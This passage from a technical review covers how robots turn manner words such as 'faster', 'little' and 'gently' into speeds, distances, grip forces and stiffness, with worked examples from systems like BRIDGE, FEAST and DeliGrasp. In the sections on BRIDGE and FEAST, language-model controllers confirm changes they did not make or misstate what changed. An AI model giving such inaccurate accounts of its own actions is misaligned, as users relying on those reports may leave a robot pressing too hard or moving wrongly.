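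Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, got a result more favourable to Zadeh. They asked 20 graduate students to judge how well phrases such as "likely" and "very likely" described the chance of a spinner landing on yellow. The effect of "very" could be tested for ten students, whose curves for the plain word rose or fell steadily. A power rule like Zadeh's fitted the judgements of seven of the ten, and a shift of the curve fitted none.

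But the test was biased against the shift. Rapoport and colleagues expected a shift to leave a constant gap between the two curves, yet they had scaled every curve to a maximum of 1, which generally forces the gap to zero at one end. So neither experiment settles whether people square the curve or shift it.

"Rather" followed no consistent pattern from person to person, and Rapoport and colleagues advise designers to avoid it.

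They also found that each person's curves stayed much the same from one session to the next, but curves for the same phrase differed substantially between people. Of 40 curves for "possible", two per person, 22 peaked in the middle, six only rose and three only fell. They warn that this should concern anyone who builds a single meaning for a word into a system. For the delivery robot, the position of the curve matters more than the exact rule for "very". If its engineer had drawn "fast" as rising from 0.6 to 1.2 metres per second, the plain word would give 1.0, which is more than "very fast" gives on the original curve.

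Zadeh's arithmetic also gives "not very" a broader meaning than people seem to. In another of Hersh and Caramazza's experiments, 45 students each judged only one phrase, and the judgments of "not very large" were close to those of "sort of small". Under Zadeh's arithmetic, "not very large" would include everything that isn't very large. A delivery robot standing still would likewise satisfy "not very fast" to degree 1, but someone who uses the phrase presumably wants the robot to move at a modest speed.

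### "Little" and "far" in a furnished room

Some of the clearest robot examples of this method concern the distance words "little" and "far", which set where the robot stops rather than how it moves. Like manner words, they depend on the comparison class, because a distance that counts as little in a hall would be far in a cupboard.

Muthugala, Srimal and Jayasekara (2017), in *Enhancing Interpretation of Ambiguous Voice Instructions based on the Environment*, give the example of a person facing a wall who is told to "move little forward". The person might go 1 to 1.5 metres if the wall is 5 metres away, but only 20 to 30 centimetres if it is 1 metre away. The paper's home robot, MIRob, accepts "little", "medium" or "far" in commands such as "move far forward". A fuzzy rule system combines the word with the free space in the room, and stretches its output curves to fit the distance to the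 first obstacle in the robot's path.

"Far" came out as 29 centimetres when 33 were free, and 199 when 252 were free. "Medium" came out as about two-thirds of the free distance each time: 48 centimetres out of 72, 181 out of 272 and 183 out of 275. In these cases the curves work much like a multiplier on the free distance, so the same set works in both a tight corner and an open room.

The 29-centimetre move also shows a weakness, because the user wanted the robot to go past the obstacle and it only moved closer. Muthugala and colleagues therefore let the user point to a spot. If the spot is more than 1.5 times as far away as the obstacle, the robot measures the free distance beyond the obstacle. If the spot is less than 0.75 times as far away, the robot looks for a nearer object beside its path and uses the distance to that object.

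Five graduate students steered the robot to marked goals in ten layouts, with and without the pointing feature. With pointing, they needed fewer commands in eight layouts, usually by one to three. The other two layouts didn't require pointing, and the number of commands was the same. The students rated how well the robot understood vague words at 8.0 out of 10 with pointing and 6.4 without. Both versions adjusted distances to the free space, so these results show the benefit of pointing but don't test the free-space rule. Five students from one university also poorly represent the older people such robots are meant to help.

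Muthugala and Jayasekara (2017), in *Enhancing User Satisfaction by Adapting Robot's Perception of Uncertain Information*, added learning from user feedback. They used fuzzy neural networks, which arrange fuzzy rules as a network with adjustable numbers, so that feedback can change how the robot interprets "little" or "far" while the room still affects the result. They report that this improved users' satisfaction during trials in a mock home. Such learning could help with the differences between people that Rapoport and colleagues found, but it also means that the engineer no longer knows exactly which curves the robot will be using a month later.

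### Easy to check, slow to build

With fixed curves, an engineer can trace every command. If the delivery robot seems too quick at 0.81 metres per second, the cause must be the curves for "fast" and "clear", the two rules or the squaring, and the engineer can change any of these and work out the new speed by hand. The output also has bounds, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. A VLA offers neither advantage by itself. However, the bounds cover only the quantities that have curves, so nothing in the example limits how hard the robot pushes if it runs into a chair.

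The drawback is that someone has to draw each curve. Modifiers take little work, since one rule for "very" applies to every word, but each base word needs a separate curve for every pairing of verb and object that changes its meaning. Five manner words, ten verbs and twenty objects would make 1,000 combinations. Users could draw some of the curves themselves, and a language model could choose a multiplier without a curve, but both approaches have their own problems.

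A curve carries over better to new situations if its horizontal axis is relative to the situation, as in MIRob, where distances are relative to the free space. For "quickly", the axis could be multiples of the robot's usual speed for the task. The steady ratios between normal and fast walking suggest that this might work. "Gently" is harder because a robot can't measure how much squeezing a glass will survive without risking breaking it, whereas its sensors can safely measure the free distance to a wall.

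## Corrections such as "slower" and "a bit harder"

Once a robot is moving, its user can watch or feel what it does and say "slower" or "a bit harder". These corrections are easier to turn into physical values than "slowly" or "hard", because the current motion is the reference point. If the robot is moving at 0.2 metres per second, any lower speed is slower, regardless of the task or who is judging.

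The robot only has to work out which action parameter to change, in which direction and by how much. The request doesn't specify the exact size of the change, but a wrong guess matters little because the user can speak again. Suppose a robot moves at 0.05 metres per second and its user would like 0.3, without knowing either number. If "faster" doubles the speed and "a bit slower" reduces it by a quarter, three requests for "faster" raise it to 0.4 and one for "a bit slower" brings it down to 0.3.

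This works only when mistakes are cheap and the user notices them. "Gentler" comes too late for a wine glass that has already cracked.

### Learning the size of a correction

A robot can learn from examples how much to change. Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, trained what they call an adverb-skill grounding. A skill here is a movement such as a throw, which the robot can vary by changing a few numbers, τ. The grounding is a function Λ that takes a phrase l and the current numbers and returns a change, which the robot adds:

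τ_next = τ + Λ(l, τ)

Because τ goes into the function, "faster" can mean a big change to one throw and a small change to another.

The robot performs the skill twice, with a random setting each time, and someone describes how the second attempt differs from the first. Each training example consists of this phrase, the first setting and the difference between the two settings. Spiegel and Konidaris converted each phrase to a short list of numbers, so "a little higher and much more to the left" became [1, −3] before scaling.

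The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, a ball had to hit a wall at a particular height and time, and the words were "faster", "slower", "higher" and "lower". A small neural network learned the function from 30 examples. In the second, a robot arm struck a puck so that it slid to a target, and the words were "higher", "lower", "left" and "right". Training for this task used 50 examples.

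The comparison method used scores instead of words. It tried random variations of the movement and shifted towards those that scored best. On average, it needed 34.1 attempts to get close enough with the ball and 16.3 with the puck, compared with 2.1 and 3.6 using adverb corrections.

The gap makes sense because a score shows only how bad an attempt was, while "much lower and to the right" gives a direction and a rough distance. The training examples also take extra attempts. Each needs two runs of the skill, so 30 examples take 60 throws and 50 take 100 shots at the puck. At a saving of 32 attempts per target, the robot makes up for the training throws after two targets. It makes up for the puck shots after about eight. The training is still worthwhile for a skill the robot will use often, since it learns the function only once.

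The experiments provide less evidence about manner words. "Higher" and "left" describe where the ball or puck ends up, which a photograph could show. The crowd workers who labelled the puck examples worked from images. Only "faster" and "slower" describe manner, and for the ball task a computer program chose the labels.

The program's rule was also odd. If a throw took one second to reach the wall, the time had to change by more than half a second before the program labeled the throw "a little" faster or slower, but for a three-second throw, 0.2 seconds was enough. People would probably need a bigger change on the longer throw. The network learned the program's rule from 30 examples, but this doesn't show that people use "faster" consistently enough to teach a network.

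Spiegel and Konidaris give "crack the egg gently" as an example command, but they didn't test any force words. They also point out that the robot has to learn a new function for each skill, and that no function can produce an effect that the skill's settings don't allow. For example, "grip it more gently" can't change a throw that has no setting for grip.

### Letting a language model choose the multiplier

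A general-purpose language model can estimate the size of a change without training examples from the robot. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes BRIDGE, a system that does this for robots that scratch, feed or wash people. The robot starts with a planned path made of waypoints, which are points its hand will pass through. Each waypoint has a time, position, speed and force.

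The language model, GPT-4.1, receives none of these numbers. Its input is the user's words, the previous exchange and, for each waypoint, only the name of the nearest body part, such as "left wrist", or "none" if the hand isn't near one. It returns multipliers, which ordinary code applies to the real speeds and forces. The model can therefore respond to "press harder" without the current force, but it would need that force to respond to "press hard".

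BRIDGE doubles or halves a value by default, but the model's instructions specify a smaller change for "slightly" and a larger one, up to a factor of about 3, for "way too". The model uses the previous exchange to interpret "a little bit more" and "undo that".

A correction can apply to the whole path, to chosen waypoints ("go faster when you move away from me") or to the area around a body part. Around a body part, the effect fades with distance d along a bell curve:

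multiplier = 1 + (k − 1) · exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = 7 centimetres

For "go faster near my wrist", k is 2, so the speed doubles at the wrist. It rises by 61% 7 centimetres away and by 14% 14 centimetres away, and hardly changes at 21 centimetres. The robot therefore speeds up and slows down gradually.

The correction "Stay away from my elbow" changes clearance. BRIDGE moves waypoints within 10 centimetres of the elbow away from it, and moves the closest ones most. A waypoint 12 centimetres from the elbow stays where it is, even if the user repeats the correction.

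Other systems also let users correct part of a path. In *MOMO* (2026), an industrial robot inserts bearing rings, and an operator can tell it to "slow down between box and station". Because language is less suited to specifying precise geometry, the operator can also use a screen and guide the arm by hand. In *OVITA*, Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the language model more freedom by having it write a short program that edits individual waypoints, which a second model explains to the user. They tried this on a robot arm, a wheeled robot and a drone. A program can make changes that a fixed list of multipliers can't, but it is harder to check before the robot moves.

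### When "faster" stops working

BRIDGE applies each correction on top of the earlier ones, but its code caps the hand's speed at 0.1 metres per second. If a spoon starts at 0.03 metres per second and the user keeps asking for it to move faster, its speed can't rise above that cap.

| Request | Calculation | New speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| "Faster" | 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "Faster" | 0.06 × 2 = 0.12, above the cap | 0.10 |
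| "Faster" | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, above the cap | 0.10 |
| "Undo that" | 0.10 × ½ = 0.05 | 0.05 |

The third request does nothing. "Undo that" then takes the spoon to 0.05, a speed it never had before, because the system undoes a doubling by halving. (This assumes that each request starts from the capped speed, which is how the system's description reads.)

BRIDGE also confirms each change aloud in a short sentence. The language model writes that sentence together with the multiplier, but it isn't given the robot's speed. After the third request, BRIDGE would presumably announce that the robot was speeding up when it wasn't.

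The maximum factor of 3 is a much weaker limit than the speed cap, because it is only a line in the model's instructions and applies to one request at a time. Three requests for "much harder" could therefore multiply the force by 27. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes no cap on force, which seems more important than a cap on speed for a robot that rubs a cloth along someone's arm. Such a robot would need a certified force limit outside the language system.

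Two feeding systems give the language model a short list of speeds to choose from. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to Obi, a commercial feeding robot. An early version instead let the model choose any speed from 0 to 80 degrees per second, with a default of 30. When users said "move a little faster", the model sometimes added 5 degrees per second and sometimes 20, an increase of 17% or 67% from the default. Users often missed the small changes and found the large ones confusing.

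Padmanabha and colleagues then replaced the range with a scale from 0 to 5, which made the changes more consistent. Each step is 16 degrees per second, so going from 2 to 3 makes the robot 50% faster, while going from 4 to 5 makes it only 25% faster. Multiplying the speed by a fixed factor would keep the proportion the same, but users can learn six levels quickly and know when they have reached the top one. They also used separate code to cap the speed at 80 degrees per second, because food could spill at Obi's full speed of 120.

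*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) limits its feeding robot to three speeds: low, medium and high. GPT-4o translates a request into new settings, and a separate check rejects any value that isn't on the approved list. The system then tells the user what it changed and what it couldn't.

Two people with limited mobility tested the system at home, eating three meals each. During the first meal, one of them said, "Feed me as fast as you can." The system sped up the drinks and the mouth wipes but reported that it had failed to speed up the fork. The user asked how to fix this, then requested high speed for the utensil, and the system confirmed the change for picking up bites. If the system had not reported the failure, the user would have had to work out why some movements were still slow.

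These reports aren't always accurate. The other user asked the robot to go faster between bites of apple, and the system replied that it had sped up for apple. FEAST doesn't seem to have separate speed settings for each food, so the chicken nuggets probably arrived faster too.

An occupational therapist who had not helped to develop FEAST then tried ten scenarios and rated the results 5 out of 5 on average. In one, the therapist asked for the mouth wipe to come within 3 centimetres of the face. The system rejected this as outside its safety limits and, when asked, gave 15 centimetres as the minimum distance. It then accepted "as close as possible". A user who doesn't know the limits can therefore have more success with a relative request than with a number.

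Both home users rated FEAST highly for adaptability, but they were co-authors of the study and knew the system well. Researchers had to step in 18 times over the six meals, mostly to fix hardware or the web page, and once because of a personal setting. Jenamani and colleagues report what the system told its users and how the users rated it, but not how fast the arm moved after each request.

### Do people notice the change?

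The BRIDGE study did measure the robot's motion, and it included a version of the robot that ignored every request. The participants were 18 people aged 74 to 90 from an independent living community, and only two had any experience with autonomous robots. Each did three tasks:

- **Scratching.** The robot scratched near the left wrist, and the participant had to direct it to some stickers on the upper forearm.
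- **Feeding.** The robot served three spoonfuls of applesauce, slowly at first, and the participant adjusted the speed until it was comfortable.
- **Bathing.** The robot wiped the left forearm four times with a dry washcloth, and the participant adjusted the force to taste.

Participants did each task three times, each time with a different version of the robot, and the order of the versions varied. One version was the full BRIDGE system. Another made the same kinds of changes but never spoke. The third paused after each request, as if working on it, and then carried on as before.

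With both working versions, participants got the scratching tool to the stickers and raised the feeding speed to three or four times its starting value. On average, the new motion began 1.7 seconds after a request ended. In scratching and bathing, participants had typically made more than 80% of their corrections before the task was 65% complete, which suggests that a few rounds of correction are usually enough.

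After each trial, participants rated six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the three tasks combined, the full system scored higher than the unchanging robot on all six. Participants also found the full system more responsive than the silent version, were more confident that it had understood them, and could tell more easily what had changed. They didn't feel reliably more in control or more successful, which makes sense because the silent robot could make the same changes.

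All the participants said they preferred the version that talked, but they disagreed about its confirmations. One felt "prepared for what's going to happen", while another thought the confirmations could become annoying over time.

Everyone valued the clarifying questions, which BRIDGE asked after 17% of people's remarks. It asks them when a remark is ambiguous, such as "This doesn't feel good", which could refer to speed, force or position. The model's instructions are to keep the question open and not suggest an answer. This avoids steering the user, although someone who doesn't know what the robot can adjust might prefer to be given options.

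Ratings for the unchanging robot differed sharply between tasks. In scratching, at least three-quarters of participants rated their success at 2 or below, since they could see that the tool never reached the stickers. In bathing, at least three-quarters rated it at 5 or above even though the robot had not altered its force, and these ratings were not reliably different from those for the full system.

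Part of the explanation may be that the original force already gave people the wipe they wanted. But some participants said they had felt the force change when it hadn't, and a few said the same about speed in the feeding task. The researchers put this down to people's tendency to believe that their actions caused whatever came next.

This undermines the evidence for force words. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* cites the high ratings in all three tasks as confirmation that users could adjust position, speed and force. The measured motion supports this for position and speed, but the ratings are the only evidence given for force, and a robot that changed nothing earned similar ratings. The study therefore can't show that BRIDGE adjusted the force correctly, though it may well have.

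*VoicePilot* has a similar problem with speed. Eleven adults aged 72 to 91, none of them disabled, tried to get a spoonful of food quickly using a single command, then said whether the robot had done it. Six said yes after the first attempt, and ten did within three.

The list of commands casts doubt on two of the six first-time successes. The speech recogniser transcribed these commands as "Feed me a scoop of granola" and "Give me a scoop of granola", neither of which contains a speed word. The participants may have said "quickly" before the microphone was ready, but the language model received only the transcript, so the robot probably moved at its usual speed. Padmanabha and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reported a change when the program was wrong and sometimes missed one when it was right.

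Mistakes like these matter outside the laboratory too, because a user who makes corrections relies on their own sense of what has changed. Someone who wrongly believes that "gentler" worked will stop asking while the robot is still pressing too hard. A spoken confirmation could make this worse if the robot bases it on the request, as BRIDGE does. A robot that measured the force after the change and reported that instead would be safer.

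## Working out a gentle grip from the object's properties

A robot can damage a fragile object before it has time to correct its grip, so its first squeeze has to be about right. *DeliGrasp* (Xie, Valentini and colleagues, 2024) proposes getting facts about the object from a language model, such as how much a raspberry weighs, and then calculating the grip force with ordinary mechanics. People often write about what things weigh but rarely about the force needed to hold them, so a model trained on text should be better at estimating weights than forces.

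### From weight to grip force

DeliGrasp starts with a description, such as "empty paper cup", and a verb, such as "pick". A camera system finds the object and measures its width. GPT-4 then estimates three properties:

- **Mass, m.**
- **Friction coefficient, μ.** This is how much sideways force the contact can resist for each newton of squeeze.
- **Spring constant, k.** This is how strongly the object resists being compressed, in newtons per metre.

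When two fingers hold an object from the sides, only friction stops it falling. If the fingers squeeze with a combined force F, friction can support up to μF. The object weighs mg, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. It stays put as long as μF is at least mg, so the smallest force that prevents slipping is

F_min = m · g / μ

Lifting with an upward acceleration a raises this force to m(g + a)/μ. Xie and colleagues left out the acceleration term because they preferred risking a slip to risking damage.

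The gripper works up to F_min gradually. It closes to the object's width and then repeats three steps until the contact force passes F_min:

1. Raise the force that the motors may apply by 0.1 · k · Δx.
2. Close by a further distance Δx, between 1 and 5 millimetres.
3. Measure the contact force.

For the same Δx, a softer object has a smaller spring constant k, so the force rises in smaller steps. The spring constant affects only this approach, not F_min.

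### A raspberry and a bottle

| | Raspberry | Spray bottle filled with water |
|---|---|---|
| Real mass | 6 g | 250 g |
| Estimated mass | 5 g | 500 g |
| Estimated friction coefficient | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Calculated F_min | 0.005 × 9.81 / 0.8 = 0.06 N | 0.5 × 9.81 / 0.4 = 12.3 N |
| Average final force | 0.28 N | 12.6 N |
| Successful grasps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The calculated forces differ by a factor of 200, with mass contributing a factor of 100 and friction a factor of 2. The gripper can't sense forces below 0.15 newtons, so it used that as its target for the raspberry and slightly exceeded it. The final forces still differ by a factor of 45.

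No single target force for "gently" could work for both the raspberry and the bottle. Xie and colleagues tried a grip that always stopped at 2 newtons, and it failed in all ten attempts with each object. It crushed the raspberry and was too weak for the bottle.

### Twelve delicate objects

The full benchmark had twelve objects, from a 0.8-gram paper aeroplane to a 900-gram bag of rice. Each method had ten attempts at each object. A grasp failed if the object slipped or was damaged in a particular way, for example if a taco shell cracked or water spilled.

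| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| DeliGrasp | 80% |
| GPT-4 estimates the force directly | 70% |
| Start at 0.5 N and tighten when the object slips | 55% |
| Start at 1.5 N and tighten when the object slips | 51% |
| Stop at 2 N | 33% |
| Stop at 10 N | 32% |
| Close to the width seen by the camera | 29% |
| Close with full force, 16 N | 28% |

Most of the advantage over the fixed forces seems to come from GPT-4's information about objects, since it scored 70% without the formula. Adding the formula raised the score by ten points. The methods that react to slipping might have done better on other hardware, because this gripper inferred force from motor current, which gives a much coarser measurement than the sensors they were designed for. DeliGrasp took about 14 seconds per grasp, compared with 1.7 seconds for a classical adaptive grip.

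None of these trials tested a manner word. The verb was always "pick", and the system in effect treated every grasp as gentle. Changing the verb did change the target force, which dropped from 3.9 newtons to 0.5 when the command was to check an avocado for ripeness. This makes sense because a robot that is only feeling an avocado doesn't have to hold it up.

### What "gently" adds

Once the robot knows the object, the slipping force sets the bottom of the usable range, and the force that damages the object sets the top. A manner word can then choose a position in between:

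F = F_slip + λ · (F_damage − F_slip)

At λ = 0 the robot barely holds the object, and at λ = 1 the grip is about to damage it. Suppose "gently" means λ = 0.1 and "firmly" means λ = 0.7. If a raspberry slips below 0.2 newtons and bruises above 1, a gentle grip is 0.28 newtons and a firm one is 0.76. If a bottle slips below 6 newtons and leaks above 16, the grips are 7 and 13 newtons. The gentle grip on the bottle is then about nine times as strong as the firm grip on the raspberry.

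DeliGrasp calculates only the bottom of this range. The top is harder to find, partly because damage doesn't always show. In the benchmark, the full 16-newton grip scored ten out of ten on a mandarin, but the researchers judged the damage themselves after each grasp. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, used patterned light to look beneath the skin of an apple just after a robot had gripped it. After a grip of 3 newtons per finger, they found signs of bruising that were invisible to the naked eye.

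When the range between slipping and bruising is narrow, the choice of word barely changes the force. If a very ripe fruit slips below 0.8 newtons and bruises above 1, switching from "gently" to "firmly" changes the force by 0.12 newtons, which is less than the smallest force DeliGrasp's gripper can sense. The range can also be empty, because some fruit bruises before friction can hold it. No choice of λ will help then, and the fruit needs a scoop or a hand underneath. Hardware can also rule out a grip. The force calculated for the bag of rice was 19.6 newtons, more than the gripper could produce, and DeliGrasp dropped the bag every time.

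### When the estimate is wrong

F_min is proportional to mass, so doubling the estimated mass doubles the force. GPT-4's mass estimates were about 2.5 times too high on average. It estimated that the paper aeroplane weighed 5 grams, six times its real mass, but this did no harm because the calculated force was still below what the gripper could sense.

Errors in the mass estimate mattered more with a wet sponge, which weighed 92 grams. One version of the system estimated 20 grams and another 200, and both failed in all ten attempts, because too low an estimate lets the sponge slip and too high an estimate makes the robot squeeze too hard. *D-REX* (2026) describes the same two failures in learned grasping policies, where a policy trained for the wrong mass made lighter objects bounce out of the hand and let heavier ones slip.

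Xie and colleagues improved the estimates by training a model on comparisons between household objects and prompting it to name something heavier and something lighter before answering. This version estimated the weight of an unusually large avocado at 300 grams, close to its real 306, and the robot picked it up in all ten attempts. The original version estimated the usual 200 grams, and the robot succeeded twice.

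On the twelve-object benchmark, though, the same improvement lowered the success rate from 80% to 75%. The average mass error fell to a factor of 1.35, but the calculated force for the taco shell dropped from 0.98 newtons to 0.20, and the shell slipped more often. The inflated masses had apparently been acting as a safety margin. A difference of six grasps in 120 could be chance, but a grip at exactly F_min leaves no margin for effects such as jolts or the twisting of an object held off-centre. *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* (2025) found that the force needed rose notably as the gripper moved away from the object's centre of mass, an effect that mg/μ leaves out.

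### Past grasps and touch

Friction is harder to guess than mass because it depends on the fingers as well as the object. In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a photograph of an object and asked for the smallest grip force that would lift it. The prompt contained no formula, but the models consistently divided the object's weight by a friction coefficient. They assumed ordinary coefficients such as 0.6, but the robot's soft fingers bent around objects and held most of them better than a coefficient of 1 would allow. For a champagne glass that needed 1 newton, the models estimated between 3.6 and 7.

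Exp-Force estimates grip force from past measurements instead of a formula. The robot first measured the force needed for 129 objects, which took about an hour. For a new object, the system retrieves the most similar ones and gives the model their photographs, masses and forces, so that it can estimate by comparison. In real tests on 30 unfamiliar objects, the share of appropriate forces rose from 63% to 87%. Excessive forces fell from 34% to 1%, but forces too weak to hold the object rose from 3% to 11%.

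A separate slip-correction program fixed all the weak grips, so using too little force was probably better than using too much. The label "appropriate" is generous, since it covers successful grips that used up to three times the minimum force. A photograph can't show whether an opaque bottle is full or empty.

Touch can. Beveridge and Nayar's robot recognises a nectarine, say, and starts from the typical properties of nectarines. It then corrects them during the grasp. The way the fruit yields as the fingers close reveals its elasticity, and the way it drags on the fingertips during the lift reveals its mass and friction. They also add a term to the slip calculation:

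μF + τA = mg

Here A is the area of contact and τ is the extra sideways force that each unit of area can hold. Soft fruit flattens against the fingers, so A grows and the fruit needs less squeezing force than mg/μ.

They compared several ways of setting the force on 5,000 simulated fruits and vegetables.

| Grip | Success | Average excess force per finger |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 N | 100% | 2.07 N |
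| Typical properties of that kind of fruit | 89% | 0.22 N |
| Properties corrected by touch | 95% | 0.21 N |
| Corrected by touch, with a safety factor of 1.25 | 99% | 0.61 N |

A manner word could naturally set the safety factor, though Beveridge and Nayar didn't connect it to language. "Gently" could mean the third row, with a few more drops and less bruising, and "firmly" the fourth. An engineer could change the safety factor directly, whereas a policy trained on labelled forces, like the one in *Tabero*, would need retraining.

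### Choosing stiffness instead of force

When a robot wipes a table or closes a drawer, how hard the arm pushes matters much more than how hard the hand grips. The pushing force depends on the arm's stiffness, and several groups have let a vision-language model choose that stiffness from camera images and the instruction.

In *OmniVIC*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) told a robot to "close the top drawer gently". At a fixed stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the robot pushed too hard, and at 300 it couldn't overcome the drawer's friction. When the model adjusted the stiffness between those values during the task, the robot closed the drawer safely in all five trials. But they didn't repeat the command without "gently", so the model may have been responding to the drawer rather than the word. *GenerativeMPC* (Fernando, Altamirano Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) links wording to behaviour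 more directly, by switching a mobile robot to a stored cautious profile in response to cues such as "carefully".

The laboratory that built OmniVIC then built *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an add-on for existing VLAs. The VLA still plans the positions, and GPT-4o-mini sets how stiffly the arm follows them. About once a second, GPT-4o-mini receives two camera images, the task and the measured forces. It classifies the moment as free motion, approach, contact or retreat, and returns a stiffness for each of three directions. It is instructed to set the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact, with less along the direction of movement than across it.

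A much faster controller, running 1,000 times a second, then adjusts the result:

K = K_model · α, with α between 0.2 and 1

The factor α falls when the measured force passes a safe level. Suppose the model chooses a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and the planned position lies 4 centimetres behind a cupboard door. The arm would press with 20 newtons, but with α at 0.2 it presses with 4. The controller also recalculates the damping from the new stiffness so the arm doesn't bounce.

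The simulated tests ran three VLAs on eight tasks, such as opening drawers and inserting pegs. A run failed if the contact force exceeded 30 newtons in three consecutive readings. The add-on raised average success from 9.9% to 17.3%. On a real robot, the stiffness stayed between 400 and 600 newtons per metre for wiping a whiteboard and between 800 and 1,000 for pushing a 3-kilogram box, and the force remained within the safe limits.

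The robot made fewer dangerous contacts, but Zhang and colleagues don't report average contact forces, so it isn't clear how much more lightly it pressed. The add-on replaced the original controller at the same time as it introduced α, so a compliant controller with a sensible fixed stiffness might have achieved part of the improvement without a language model.

How hard a robot presses depends on both its stiffness and how far its planned position lies beyond the surface. If the planned position is exactly on a whiteboard, the virtual spring isn't stretched, and the force is zero at any stiffness. In *CompVLA*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a VLA to predict both a stiffness and a small shift of the target into the surface. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a 1-centimetre shift gives 5 newtons of force. Their robot averaged 67% on three contact tasks, against 54%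 for the best alternative. When they removed the shift but kept the predicted stiffness, the share of letters the robot erased from a whiteboard fell from 96% to 7%.

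## Speed words in learned robot policies

An ordinary VLA hardly responds to speed words, though they ought to be the easiest manner words for it, because a robot can measure its own speed without extra sensors. When Lee and colleagues added "quickly" or "slowly" to the instructions for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, it scored 52.6%, which is near chance. They tested it on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects.

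Most of the tasks have two steps, such as picking up a mug and then placing it, and the test used "quickly" and "slowly" in both orders. A robot that ignores the words would therefore score about 50%. For example, if it always picks up the mug quickly and places it slowly, it would pass every test of "quickly pick up the mug, then slowly place it" and fail every test with the words swapped.

Speed words do register in π0.5's internal signals, from which Lee and colleagues could work out the requested speed for 97.5% of the same instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of what happens inside VLAs, found a similar result for instructions in general. Its classifiers could decode an instruction's grounding more than 99% of the time, which places the fault later, where the model produces movements. This is plausible because training recordings seldom pair a speed word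 with a matching speed. Researchers have tried to connect the words to movement speeds by retraining the model, changing its internal signals, and scaling its movements from outside.

### Retraining with recordings at several speeds

*TempoVLA* makes faster and slower versions of existing recordings, to avoid demonstrating every task again at several speeds. A recording is a list of small movements that the robot makes at a fixed rate, so fewer, larger movements give a faster version. To speed a recording up by a factor of 1.5, a program adds up three consecutive movements and splits the total into two equal ones. For example, movements of 4, 5 and 6 millimetres become two of 7.5 millimetres. To halve the speed, the program splits each movement in two.

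Before merging movements, the program cuts the recording wherever the hand reverses direction or switches between moving and turning, and wherever the gripper opens or closes. It never merges movements across a cut, so a grasp can't be combined with the lift that follows.

When the researchers replayed the recorded movements blindly in the simulator, 97.6% succeeded at the original speed, 81.6% at 1.5 times that speed and 67.5% at double. A policy trained on the faster versions can do better because it receives new camera images as it moves and can correct its path.

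The researchers trained π0.5 on these versions and compared three ways of giving it the speed:

- **Text.** A sentence such as "Perform the task at 1.5x speed" comes before the instruction.
- **A separate signal.** A small network turns the number into an adjustment to each layer that generates movements.
- **Learned inputs.** The model receives a short set of trained inputs for each speed, between the images and the instruction.

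With speeds from 0.75 to 1.5, the average success rates were similar (96.8%, 96.8% and 96.5%), so the researchers chose the simplest option, the sentence. If a sentence works as well as a dedicated input, training with "quickly" in place of "at 1.5x speed" would presumably work too, although someone would still have to decide that "quickly" means 1.5x.

They then trained one policy on a much wider range of speeds to find where control breaks down.

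| Requested speed | Actual speed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 0.28× | 75.8% |
| 0.5× | 0.53× | 92.8% |
| 1× | 1× | 96.6% |
| 1.5× | 1.36× | 96.6% |
| 2× | 1.60× | 88.3% |
| 3× | 1.54× | 56.0% |
| 4× | 1.63× | 34.3% |

Above twice normal speed, the robot gets less reliable without getting faster. The controller can't complete such large movements in one time step, and the average shortfall grows from 3.8 centimetres at normal speed to 14.6 centimetres at four times normal speed. At a quarter of normal speed, the movements are so small that the hand sometimes hovers around an object without ever grasping it.

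On a real Franka arm, requested speeds of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 produced actual speeds of 0.63, 1.29 and 1.48. At normal speed, the policy succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 80% for one trained only on the original recordings. Each policy had 50 runs, so the difference is four runs and may be due to chance.

In those tests the experimenters set the speed. In another, GPT-4o set it every few moments based on two camera views. Its prompt specified 1.5 times normal speed for most of the task and 1.0 only for precise work such as grasping. GPT-4o used lower speeds than the prompt specified, mostly 1.0 or 1.25, but the robot still averaged 1.21 times normal speed and succeeded in 96% of runs.

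GPT-4o is prompted to judge the scene, but the prompt has no slot for the user's wishes about speed. Adding one would be a small change. GPT-4o might then turn "quickly, but watch the glass" into different speeds at different moments, which a single number for the whole task can't do.

### The speed label in π0.7

π0.7 also learns speed from labelled recordings, but without altering them. Its labels for length, quality and mistakes go into the prompt as plain text, such as "Speed: 8000", which is 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. Ai and colleagues leave out all these labels in 15% of training examples, and sometimes omit just one, so that the model also works without them.

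When the robot runs, the engineers set the speed label to the 15th percentile of recorded lengths for the task. That asks for a run shorter than about 85% of the recordings. They also always ask for the top quality score and no mistakes. To strengthen the effect of the labels, they can have the model predict movements with and without them and exaggerate the difference. In simplified form:

movement = with + β · (with − without), with β between 1.3 and 2.2

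If the model predicts 12 millimetres with the labels and 10 without, a β of 1.7 gives 15.4.

The speed comes from statistics about past runs, not from the user's manner word. An engineer could tie "quickly" to the 15th percentile of run length and "slowly" to the 85th. This might work better than a fixed multiplier, because percentiles reflect how much the speed of each task varies. "Quickly" could then mean a large change in speed for folding laundry and a small one for pouring.

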